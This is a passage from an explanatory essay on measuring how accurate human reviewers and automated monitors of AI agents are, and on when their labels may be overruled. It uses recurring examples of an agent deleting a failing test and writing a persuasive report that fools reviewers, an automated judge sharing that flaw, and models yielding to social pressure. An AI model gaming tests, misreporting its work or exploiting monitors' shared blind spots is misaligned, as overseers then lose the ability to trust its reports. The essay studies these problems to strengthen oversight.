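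Small mistakes in the assumed error rates matter most when harm is rare. If the team in the example assumed that its reviewer's specificity was 90% instead of the true 95%, it would estimate that 2.5% of the transcripts were harmful, a quarter of the true figure. If it assumed 85%, the estimate would be negative, so the team would at least know that the assumption was wrong. A team that is unsure of the error rates can repeat the calculation over a range of them. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* does this for software that looks for strokes on brain scans, varying the assumed sensitivity of the radiologists' diagnosis from 95% to 99% and its specificity from 97% to 99.9%.

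### Later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether a reviewer was right. Code that the reviewer approved may crash after a month, or an investigation may show that an agent leaked a file. Medical researchers also use later outcomes, and the FDA accepts clinical follow-up as part of the standard against which a company tests a new product.

Estimating accuracy is difficult because people usually learn the outcome for only some items. Suppose the team investigates all 115 transcripts that the reviewer flagged and a random tenth of the 885 others. It finds 70 harmful transcripts among those flagged and about 3 in the random sample. If the team uses only the investigated transcripts, the reviewer seems to have caught 70 of 73 harmful ones, a sensitivity of 96%. The apparent specificity falls to 66% because harmless transcripts are far more likely to be investigated if the reviewer flagged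 them than if the reviewer passed them.

*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods in medicine, calls this partial verification bias. When the investigated items are a random sample, the team can correct for it by counting each transcript from the second group ten times, which brings the sensitivity back to 70%. But real incidents aren't a random sample. A deleted test may never cause a visible failure, and subtle harm is easier for a reviewer to miss and less likely to be discovered later. An action that a reviewer refuses never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have done damage.

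### Inferring accuracy from votes

Planted items and later outcomes both supply some correct answers, but a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 uses only the reviewers' votes. It needs at least three reviewers, or two reviewers and a monitor. With only two reviewers, the table of votes gives three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of harmful items and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Adding a third reviewer gives seven numbers and seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them.

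The method estimates the truth and the reviewers' accuracy together:

1. Label every item by majority vote.
2. Score each reviewer against these labels to estimate their sensitivity and specificity, and count the share of harmful items.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each item is harmful, which gives more weight to the votes of accurate reviewers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities as the labels, until the estimates stop changing.

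Suppose a second reviewer, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, also labels the 1,000 transcripts. If both reviewers flag a transcript and the monitor doesn't, the majority vote is "harmful". Once the method has worked out everyone's accuracy, it calculates the odds of harm as

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.70 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.98) = 0.63.

Odds of 0.63 mean a probability of 39%, so the transcript is more likely to be harmless.

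Agreement between reviewers can show who is accurate, even when their votes are the only data. If their errors are independent, two reviewers will flag the same transcripts more often than chance only if both respond to real harm. The reviewer who shares the most flags with everyone else, after allowing for chance, is therefore the most accurate.

| Pair | Transcripts both flagged | Expected by chance | Excess |
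|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and first reviewer | 6.7% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Monitor and second reviewer | 7.8% | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| First and second reviewers | 6.1% | 2.0% | 4.1% |

Medical statisticians developed the same idea to evaluate diagnostic tests. They call it a latent class model, because the true class of each patient, ill or healthy, is latent (hidden). For three tests, Subtil and colleagues give a formula for the sensitivity of each. For the monitor it is

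sensitivity = share flagged + √(E₁ × E₂ / E₃) × √((1 − h) / h),

where E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the excesses in the three rows of the table and h is the share of transcripts that are harmful, which follows from the number that all three flagged. The result is 0.113 + 0.279 × 3, or 95%, which is correct.

The method also needs most reviewers to be better than chance, because the votes fit equally well if every "harmful" means "harmless" and every reviewer is usually wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which describes the method for automated judges, chooses between these two interpretations by agreement with the majority vote.

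Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. Suppose the second reviewer also has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, but both reviewers read only the closing reports, so their labels match on every transcript. The model then estimates that both reviewers are perfectly accurate, and the monitor's estimated sensitivity falls back to 59%. A thousand more transcripts would only make these wrong estimates look more precise. Similarly, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that more data can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong" if its method of combining judges doesn't fit how they behave.

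Researchers have added item difficulty to these models, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a recent one that allows for correlations between automated judges. But the votes may not show which model is right. The FDA cautions that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of sensitivity, so it recommends reporting results from several models.

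### Bounds for correlated errors

A team that doesn't want to assume anything about how errors are related can calculate the best and worst cases. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) does this for BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test. In the final results of its maker's comparison with laboratory PCR tests, BinaxNOW missed 15.4% of the people who tested positive by PCR, but PCR also misses some infections.

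Obradović assumed that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. In the worst case, the rapid test also missed every infection that PCR missed, so it missed 0.9 × 15.4% + 10% = 23.9% of all infections. In the best case, it missed 20%. It can't have caught many of the infections that PCR missed, because very few people who were negative by PCR tested positive on the rapid test. Both figures are higher than the 15.4% suggested by comparing the rapid test directly with PCR.

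These bounds are narrow because Obradović assumed that PCR gives no false positives. The reviewer in the example gives many, so the bounds on the monitor are far apart. In the worst case, the monitor repeated all 45 of the reviewer's false alarms and missed all 30 harmful transcripts that the reviewer missed, so only 22.4 of its flags would be on harmful transcripts. In the best case, 97.4 would be. So even if the team knows the reviewer's error rates exactly, it can conclude only that the monitor's sensitivity is between 22% and 97%.

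Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Obradović considers assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference test is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error. This is plausible when both tests use the same nasal swab, or when a reviewer and a monitor both rely on an agent's account of its work. In the example, this assumption would narrow the range to 22% to 60%. But a wrong assumption can exclude the true value. The monitor's errors in the example were independent of the reviewer's, so its true sensitivity of 95% lies outside the narrower range.

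Shared errors can also distort a choice between two monitors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* describes simulations that compared two tests against the same imperfect standard. The estimated difference in their sensitivity or specificity was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's errors and the other test's errors were not. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a comparison if only one monitor was trained on labels from the reviewers who are now scoring both.

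### Rechecking only the disagreements

One approach is to have an expert recheck only the items on which two methods disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis and have argued about it since the 1990s. Its weakness is that the expert never rechecks items on which both methods made the same error.

In the example, the reviewer and the monitor disagree on about 93 transcripts. Suppose a perfect expert rechecks them and the team corrects the reviewer's labels. The corrected labels then mark 99.4 transcripts as harmful. The monitor flagged 95.9 of these, so its estimated sensitivity is 96.5%, which is slightly too high but much closer to the truth than 59%.

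The result is much worse if the reviewer and the monitor miss the same harmful transcripts. Suppose a persuasive closing report fools both of them on 25 of the 30 harmful transcripts that the reviewer misses, and everything else stays the same. The monitor's true sensitivity is then only 71.5%, but the expert never sees those 25 transcripts because the reviewer and the monitor agree that they are harmless.

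| Monitor's sensitivity | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 95.0% | 71.5% |
| Scored against the reviewer | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| After rechecking the disagreements | 96.5% | 95.4% |

A team that rechecked only the disagreements would reach almost the same conclusion about both monitors, even though one misses more than a quarter of the harmful transcripts.

The FDA shows the same problem with 220 hypothetical patients. A new test and an older one disagree on nine of them, and both are wrong on seven others. After an expert settles the nine disagreements, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases (98%), but it actually detects 44 of 51 (86%).

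Rechecking only the disagreements can only make the new method look better, because it turns some disagreements into agreements and never the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would improve the apparent agreement. If the team in the first example settled every disagreement by coin toss, the monitor's apparent sensitivity would rise from 59% to 79%.

Defenders of discrepant analysis reply that the uncorrected comparison may be even further from the truth. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, agree that either figure can be closer. Subtil and colleagues also expected the method to do badly, but in a setting based on studies of infectious disease it usually did better than the simpler alternatives they tried, overstating sensitivity by only two to five percentage points. They assumed independent errors, as in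 the middle column of the table, so their result offers little reassurance to a team whose reviewers and monitor read the same persuasive reports and may make the same mistakes.

### Audits that start from a model's failures

Some audits recheck only the items a model got wrong, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did. This is a form of discrepant analysis in which the model is the new method and the answer key is the old one, so it can't find mistakes that the two share.

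Guo measured how much such an audit finds and misses, using the 50,000 ImageNet images that people had relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that every model in a group of 66 got wrong, 61% had wrong labels, so checking a model's failures is an efficient way to find bad labels. But those images contained only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, and applying the 61% to the whole collection would overstate the error rate more than fivefold.

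Guo also rescored the best of 103 models on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard. When either the old or the new labels counted as correct, so that the model's score could not fall, its accuracy rose by 8.0 percentage points. When only the new labels counted, on the images where this was possible, it rose by 1.0 point. Of the answers originally scored as correct, 13% had matched a wrong label, and losing them cancelled nearly all of the model's gains.

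The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the items on which the votes agree. For each combination of votes, the team multiplies the number of items by the share of the sample that the expert finds harmful, then adds up the results. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with 3,000 invented specimens. An expert rechecks 200 from each of the four combinations, or 800 in all, and the correction raises the new test's estimated sensitivity from 90% to 95.6%. A simple random sample would need about 1,450 expert checks to give an equally precise estimate.

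The savings are smaller when the missed items are rare. In the example with the shared blind spot, 863 transcripts have no flag from either the reviewer or the monitor, and 25 of those are harmful. If an expert rechecks 200 of the 863, they will find about six harmful ones. Scaling up from this sample gives the right sensitivity on average, but chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 61% to 87%. Still, a single sample would usually show that 95% is much too high.

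### A few gold labels and many machine labels

A pipeline may have millions of machine labels but only a few hundred from experts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating the machine labels as real observations makes researchers too likely to report effects that don't exist. Using only the experts' labels avoids this but gives an imprecise estimate.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two. In its simplest form,

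estimate = average machine label on the unchecked items + average of (gold label − machine label) on the checked items.

Suppose the monitor from the example flags 11.3% of 100,000 transcripts. Experts and the monitor then both label 500 more, chosen at random. In this sample, the experts find 10% harmful and the monitor flags 11.3%, so the team subtracts 1.3 percentage points from the monitor's rate on the 100,000 transcripts, giving an estimate of 10%. The margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.6 points for the 500 expert labels alone. Without the monitor, the team would need nearly four times as many expert labels to get the same precision.

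The estimate can be unbiased even if the monitor is biased, because the monitor's average bias can be estimated from the checked items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) generalizes this method by multiplying every machine label by a factor λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine labels, and the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ.

In practice, people often choose λ from the same data, and with few gold labels this can make the estimate worse. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a popular version of the method beats the gold labels alone only if the machine labels correlate strongly enough with them. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the correlation must be at least 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of gold labels. That is 0.2 for 27 gold labels and 0.1 for 102. Yes-or-no labels don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only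 a rough guide for them.

All of this assumes the gold labels are right. If the team replaces its experts with the reviewer from the example, who flags 11.5% of transcripts, the estimate becomes 11.5%.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested how much this harms a closely related method. They simulated datasets of 50,000 items with known answers and estimated how strongly one feature was related to the true label, where the correct value was 1. Estimates that relied on uncorrected machine or human labels were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and their 95% intervals never contained the correct value. Combining two reviewers' labels didn't help, because both tended to be wrong on the same difficult items.

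Errors in the combined human labels had less effect on estimates of simple rates. When Chew and Williams used those labels to estimate the overall share of positive items, the average error was under one percentage point because false alarms and misses largely cancelled out. But the intervals around these estimates were still too narrow and contained the true share only 43% to 82% of the time.

Their solution is to check the checkers. A machine labels everything, two reviewers label a random tenth, and an adjudicator settles some of the items the reviewers labelled. The adjudicator can concentrate on disagreements, but every agreement must also have some chance of selection, and the team has to know that chance. A statistical model then predicts the adjudicator's label for each reviewed item. For an item that the adjudicator did label, the corrected value is

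prediction + (adjudicator's label − prediction) / chance of selection.

Suppose both reviewers call a transcript harmless, the model predicts a 5% chance that the adjudicator would call it harmful, and transcripts like it have a 10% chance of being selected. If the adjudicator does call it harmful, the transcript's corrected value is 0.05 + 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.55. That value makes no sense as a label for one transcript, but the transcript also represents about nine similar ones that the adjudicator never saw, so the average is still correct.

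With this correction, the 95% intervals in the simulations contained the correct value about 95% of the time. When the reviewers' labels were informative, the typical error was also 10–17% smaller than with the adjudicator's labels alone. But Chew and Williams found that the method does not remove the adjudicator's own bias. If the adjudicator also trusts the agent's closing report, the transcript with the deleted test will still count as harmless.

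## Which questions should human judgement still settle?

A team that knows how often its reviewers are wrong still has to decide which of their labels it may overrule. That depends on why it asked a person. It may have asked because the person was likely to be right, because the question was about the person's own preferences, or because the person had the right to decide and would have to answer for the result. Evidence that the person makes mistakes undermines only the first reason.

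### Three reasons to defer to a person

An engineer who reviews a program and labels it "correct" is giving an opinion about a fact. The developer wanted that opinion only as evidence of whether the program works, so if the program crashes on ordinary input, the crash is better evidence than the label.

Users' own judgement should still settle which reply they prefer. If a user compares two replies about a leaking tap and prefers the shorter one, a plumber might show that the longer one is more accurate, but that wouldn't change which one the user prefers. The user may not have noticed that the shorter reply leaves out turning off the water, and might change their mind on hearing this. The developer can find out by telling them and asking again. Changing the label without asking would replace the user's preference with a guess about it.

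The third reason applies when a hospital manager approves an AI agent to reorder medicines without anyone checking each order. If the manager believes the agent will get one order in 10,000 wrong, but tests show that it gets one in 500 wrong, the hospital should discard the manager's estimate. But the tests don't settle whether that error rate is acceptable in return for the time the nurses save, and they don't make the tester responsible for the patients. The hospital should show the manager the new figure and ask for a new decision. If the manager keeps ignoring such evidence, somebody with authority over the manager can give the job to another person, but the authority doesn't pass automatically to the person or system that makes the best forecasts.

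### Do people know what they prefer?

The second reason assumes that people have preferences and can report them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited online. They read pairs of AI replies, chose the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected reply under a heading that said they had selected it. People noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a reply that connected the name "morning star" with Venus, but after the swap praised the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

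This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The new page showed only one reply, so participants had to remember what they had read, and some may have noticed the swap but said nothing. About 40% showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. Showing them both replies again and asking them to choose would have been a better test of whether their preferences were stable. Still, a person who will defend either reply probably had only a weak preference, and a pipeline that stores one click doesn't record how strong the preference was.

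People can also be wrong about why they prefer something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who handle email at work to choose, from pairs of situations, the one where they would rather have AI help with a draft. They then ranked four possible influences on their choices. On average, they ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relationship with what they had chosen. The effort of writing the email was the best predictor.

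Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong, because participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally (2.06 and 2.18 on average). Rules based on participants' stated preferences predicted 57.7% of their choices, only slightly less than the 61.3% predicted by rules based on their behaviour. But giving all four influences equal weight predicted 58.9%, so asking people to explain themselves didn't improve the predictions. A developer should therefore give more weight to what users choose than to how they explain those choices, especially when writing instructions for reviewers about what users want.

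Even a clear choice may not last. A student might prefer a chatbot's finished essay to its hints on Monday, and wish in the exam that they had taken the hints. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an interaction by what it calls reflective endorsement:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T).

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at a later time T, and D_refl measures how much they would then endorse what happened. The score depends on T, since the student may be pleased on Tuesday but regret it in June. The system may also have shaped the later preferences. If a chatbot has gradually convinced someone of a falsehood, they may sincerely endorse the conversations that did it.

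Immediate ratings have this weakness too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on real conversations with Claude that users rated favourably even though their beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality. It also cites evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them.

Developers can't ask reviewers to reflect at length on every pair of replies, but they can for a sample. Reviewers would see both replies again on another day, with any factual errors pointed out, and write down what they care about before choosing. If these considered choices often differ from their original ones, developers should label the original choices as first impressions and avoid training a model to optimise for them.

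### Can a considered judgement be mistaken?

Suppose the user knows all the relevant facts, has had time to think, and still prefers the shorter reply. Philosophers disagree about whether this judgement could be wrong.

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a preference can't be true or false. People call a preference unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses a method that won't achieve their goal, but in both cases the belief is what's mistaken. By Hume's account, the person in the earlier experiment who always prefers poems about the sun isn't making a mistake.

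Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) leaves more room for people to be wrong about their own good. Railton identifies what is good for a person with what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid knowledge of their situation and reasoned without mistakes. Nobody has such knowledge, so even a careful judgement may be wrong. But the standard still comes from that person, with fuller knowledge and better reasoning.

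Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a man who cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows exactly how the agony will feel. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational even though it involves no false belief.

Labels such as "harmful" are closer to moral judgements than to tastes. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave little weight to moral judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset, or when they stand to gain. He treated the rest, which he called "considered judgements", as a starting point. People may revise them to fit their general principles, or revise the principles to fit the judgements. A person can therefore find that a considered judgement was mistaken, but only by comparing it with their other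 convictions.

These views have similar consequences for most labels. If a preference rests on a false belief, the developer should correct the belief and ask again. The developer would need a view like Parfit's to call a fully informed preference mistaken on a matter of taste. Even that view wouldn't give the developer, or its model, the right to choose for the user.

### What European law requires

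The right to decide is often a legal matter. The EU's AI Act puts its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification and some AI in products such as medical devices. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

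- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

An overseer can reverse the system's output without first proving that they are right more often than the system, so the power to override rests mainly on the third reason for deference. A separate rule, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, does require organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

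Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, border control, migration and asylum. The second check adds little if both people misjudge the same photographs, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to find out whether they do.

By contrast, Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this requirement to labels too. Companies also need suitable practices for labelling data and for stating what they assume the data measure. The Act therefore treats a label in a dataset as a measurement that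 may be wrong, but it lets a person who oversees the finished system overrule that system without a similar check for errors.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national arrangements that companies depend on were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Most systems in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

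### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for companies that want to sell medical devices containing AI is more specific about labels. It defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition, which is a more modest claim than ground truth. Under the draft, a company should explain how it set this standard, how uncertain the standard is, and what it did with unclear or missing cases.

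If the standard comes from clinicians, the company should also report how many took part, their qualifications, what information they had, and how it combined their judgements and settled disagreements. It should measure how much clinicians disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and assess whether that variation is normal for the task. For labels in general, the FDA recommends that reviewers work without knowing each other's decisions, and asks for a detailed plan for handling wrong labels.

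The guidance isn't binding and is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

Earlier sections give reason to doubt what both sets of rules assume about reviewers. Article 14 relies on awareness to counter automation bias, but people in the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind relied too much on an automated judge's verdict even after being warned that it could be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can at every decision. The FDA assumes less, because it asks for evidence about the clinicians. But measuring how much they vary won't expose a mistake they all share, and the draft sets no general minimum for how many clinicians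 are needed or how closely they must agree.

### Does this put AI in charge of AI?

One objection to demoting human labels is that it gives authority to the kind of system that people are supposed to oversee. An automated judge that can overrule human reviewers may share flaws with the agent it checks if the two are closely related. For example, the judge might approve the deletion of a failing test because it has the same flaw that led the agent to delete it. The judge's higher average accuracy would matter little if its mistakes were concentrated on the behaviour that people most needed to catch.

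Social pressure can also easily sway automated judges. Wu had models choose between two replies, then pressured them to switch. The median of the 13 models switched 91% of the time. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, but an agent that writes its own report could apply such pressure to the model that reads it.

Demoting human labels might also make human reviewers worse. Mitchell and colleagues apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency that needs them. Some of the evidence that this is happening with AI agents comes from user reports and early studies, so it is uncertain how fast or how far skills decline.

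Keeping a person nominally in charge can be worse than admitting that nobody is checking. Suppose a company believes its reviewers catch 90% of dangerous commands, but they catch only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment on live approval. Out of 100 dangerous commands, the company expects 10 to get through, but about 86 do. It may give the agent access that it would have refused if it had known the true rate. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on careless approvals, later oversight may become even weaker.

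The reply is convincing about accuracy, but it doesn't justify giving the final decision to a model. A developer can stop treating a reviewer's "harmless" as proof and still leave the reviewer in charge. For example, the developer could let a monitor block an action that a person has approved, but not release one that a person has refused. In Anthropic's experiment, this rule would have caught slightly more than the monitor alone. An accountable person could lift a mistaken block after reviewing the reasons for it.

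The person in charge also needs a fair chance to do the job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest choosing overseers who don't benefit from approving the work, and giving them a break or more training when they miss planted errors. They acknowledge that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

### Splitting a mixed question

A developer can split a label such as "harmful" into a question of fact and a question of value, as in the case of the deleted test. Gaube and colleagues likewise list detecting inaccurate outputs and judging fairness as separate parts of oversight.

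Suppose a chatbot explains how to open a common padlock without a key. Most people who ask are locked out of their own shed, but a few are thieves. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, both label the reply "harmful". A better form would ask them two questions:

1. For every 2,000 locked-out people the reply helps, how many extra thefts does it cause?
2. How many extra thefts would be acceptable in return for helping those 2,000 people?

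The first question is factual, though difficult. It depends on whether the method works, how easily thieves could find it elsewhere, and how many would use it. Locksmiths and crime researchers could help answer it, and so could a model with a good record on similar questions. The second question is about values. In this invented example, Ana would accept up to 20 thefts and Ben would accept up to 2.

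| Extra thefts per 2,000 people helped | Ana's label | Ben's label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | harmful | harmful |
| 5 | harmless | harmful |
| 1 | harmless | harmless |

Ana and Ben both assumed the reply would cause about 50 thefts, so their labels matched even though their values were very different. If research then shows that the true figure is about 5, because the method is already on the first page of any web search, Ana's label was wrong by her own standards, and the developer can correct it without overruling her values. Ben's label doesn't change, and more data about thefts at this level won't settle his disagreement with Ana. Someone accountable for the chatbot's policy should choose the limit, not whichever reviewer happened to get the item. If the estimate later falls to 1, the developer can update both labels from the stored answers.

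The division is rarely this clear. Whoever wrote the form made a value judgement in deciding to count only thefts and locked-out people as consequences. Reviewers may not have a settled limit and could give a different number next week. A reviewer who thinks a chatbot simply shouldn't teach strangers to open locks has no number to enter, so the form also needs a space for that objection.

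## What evidence justifies overruling a human label?

When a label records a fact, better evidence can overrule it, but a team first has to decide what counts as better. Most teams would test a new monitor against their reviewers' labels and trust it if the two usually matched. If the team later lets the monitor overrule a reviewer, it is relying on a test that counted every disagreement with reviewers against the monitor.

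### How thermometers came to correct touch

Scientists once had the same problem with temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how they solved it. People originally judged heat by touch. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, had no numbered scale and showed only whether something was getting hotter or colder. People had reason to trust a thermoscope because its liquid rose when things felt warmer. Today, nearly everyone would trust a thermometer over their own skin.

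In a familiar demonstration, someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in the same lukewarm bowl. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives one steady reading. We can trust the thermoscope over touch here without proving that it is right in general, because the two sensations conflict and there is an obvious explanation for the mistake, which is that each hand feels the temperature relative to the water it was just in.

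Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, which the HPS Podcast summarises as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it. It begins with accepting the existing standard for the time being, which Chang calls the principle of respect. People would have thrown away a thermoscope that showed ice to be hotter than boiling water. Likewise, a monitor should agree with reviewers on clear cases before anyone relies on it for doubtful ones.

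But agreement on clear cases isn't enough. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a comparison of three thermometers filled with different liquids. All three read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, because their makers had marked the scales at those two points. But when the mercury thermometer read 25, the alcohol one read 22 and the water one read 5. Someone who checked them only at the two marked points would have thought them equally good, and a team that tests its monitors only on blatant misconduct could make the same mistake.

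Touch isn't precise enough to settle which liquid to trust, so the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. Regnault therefore preferred air. Since one object can't have two temperatures at once, the disagreement ruled out mercury, though the closer agreement among air thermometers didn't prove them correct.

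A team can test an automated judge in a similar way by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of its instructions or the order of two answers. If the verdicts change, the team knows without consulting a reviewer that at least one is wrong. Verdicts that stay the same show that the judge is consistent, but it may still be wrong every time.

The analogy with labels is plausible because some measurements still depend on people's senses. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that tests of people's sense of smell face the same basic problems as physical measurements, and that epistemic iteration addresses both. But automated judges are less independent of human judgment than thermometers were. Mercury and air expand regardless of how a hand feels heat, whereas language models learn from what people write and often from reviewers' labels, so a model can easily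 have the same blind spots as the people it is meant to correct.

### Tests for replacing a reviewer

Researchers have developed statistical tests for deciding when a model may take a reviewer's place. The best known is the Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced in January 2025. It needs at least three reviewers and usually 50 to 100 items. For labels that are categories, it works like this:

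1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining reviewers who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the reviewer set aside.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the reviewer's, and how often the reviewer's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Use a significance test to check whether the model's rate is higher than the reviewer's rate minus an allowance, ε.
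5. Do this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose two reviewers and the model label a transcript "harmful" and a third reviewer labels it "harmless". When the team sets the third reviewer aside, the model wins because its label matches those of both remaining reviewers, while the third reviewer's label matches neither. When the team sets aside either of the other two, the model ties with that reviewer because they gave the same label.

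The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. A model could therefore pass by doing at least as well as an expert on 75% of items, even if the expert did at least as well as the model on 90%. That may justify using the model to save money, but it is poor evidence for letting the model overrule the expert.

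Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and nine of the datasets had at least one model that passed. A pass often applied only to a narrow question. For example, when describing photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry.

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same reviewers to label all the items, which is impractical for many projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement in November 2026. The new version, AltRA-Test, compares panels of labels instead of individual reviewers. A program draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It measures agreement among the three with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two reviewers. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's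 and measures agreement again. With panels of three and the recommended setting, it calculates

mixed agreement − human agreement + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

The last term allows a small loss in agreement, which grows as people disagree more. If human agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel's agreement may fall to just above 0.56. The program repeats the calculation several hundred times with new random samples, and the model passes if the result is positive in at least 95% of the runs.

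Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompting method. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, but none passed at rating how lonely a writer seemed. Human agreement on loneliness was 0.90, and it fell to 0.61 or lower when the panel included a model.

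Passing the test means little if the reviewers barely agree with each other. In simulations with human agreement below 0.05, a model that labelled items at random passed 62% to 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall and still conflict with some of the reviewers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of reviewers, but three of them failed when compared with its Latinx members alone.

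### Why agreement can't justify overruling the pool

Both tests measure how well a model fits in with a group of reviewers, so neither can show that the model is right where the group is wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, a judge gets the highest possible score by always predicting the reviewers' majority vote, even on items where the majority is wrong.

Even a perfect judge can fail. In the earlier invented example, the reviewers share a misreading on 20% of the items, and each is right 70% of the time overall. Half the items are truly bad. The table compares a judge that is always right with one that shares the misreading and is also right 70% of the time.

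| | Judge that is always right | Judge that shares the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 70% |
| Judge does at least as well as the reviewer set aside | 79.8% of items | 93.2% |
| Reviewer set aside does at least as well as the judge | 92.3% of items | 93.2% |
| Alternative Annotator Test, with ε = 0.1 | fails | passes |
| Agreement on a mixed panel (0.65 without the judge) | 0.48 | 0.65 |
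| AltRA-Test, which requires more than 0.615 | fails | passes |

With enough items, the judge that is wrong 30% of the time passes both tests and the perfect judge fails both. The perfect judge would pass the first test with the larger allowances for trained workers or experts, but only because those allowances permit more disagreement, and it would still score worse than the flawed judge.

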